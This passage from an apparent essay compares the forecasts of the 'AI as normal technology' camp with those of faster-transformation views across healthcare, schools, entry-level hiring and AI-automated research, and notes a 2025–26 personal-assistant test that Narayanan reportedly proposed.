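| Ordinary illness | Patients get advice from AI and still see a clinician for most treatment | Insurers pay for care that no clinician has seen, and clinic visits drop by more than half |
| Schools | AI tutors work alongside about as many teachers | Teacher numbers fall much faster than pupil numbers |
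| Beginners in office jobs | Hiring recovers as firms create new tasks | Hiring keeps falling, and older workers follow |
| The years after AI automates AI research | Services change over decades | Services change within a few years |

The last row matters most because the two camps differ there about cause and effect as well as dates. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also named an earlier test, saying he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, and nobody defined "fairly general-purpose" in advance, so each side can interpret the result its own way.
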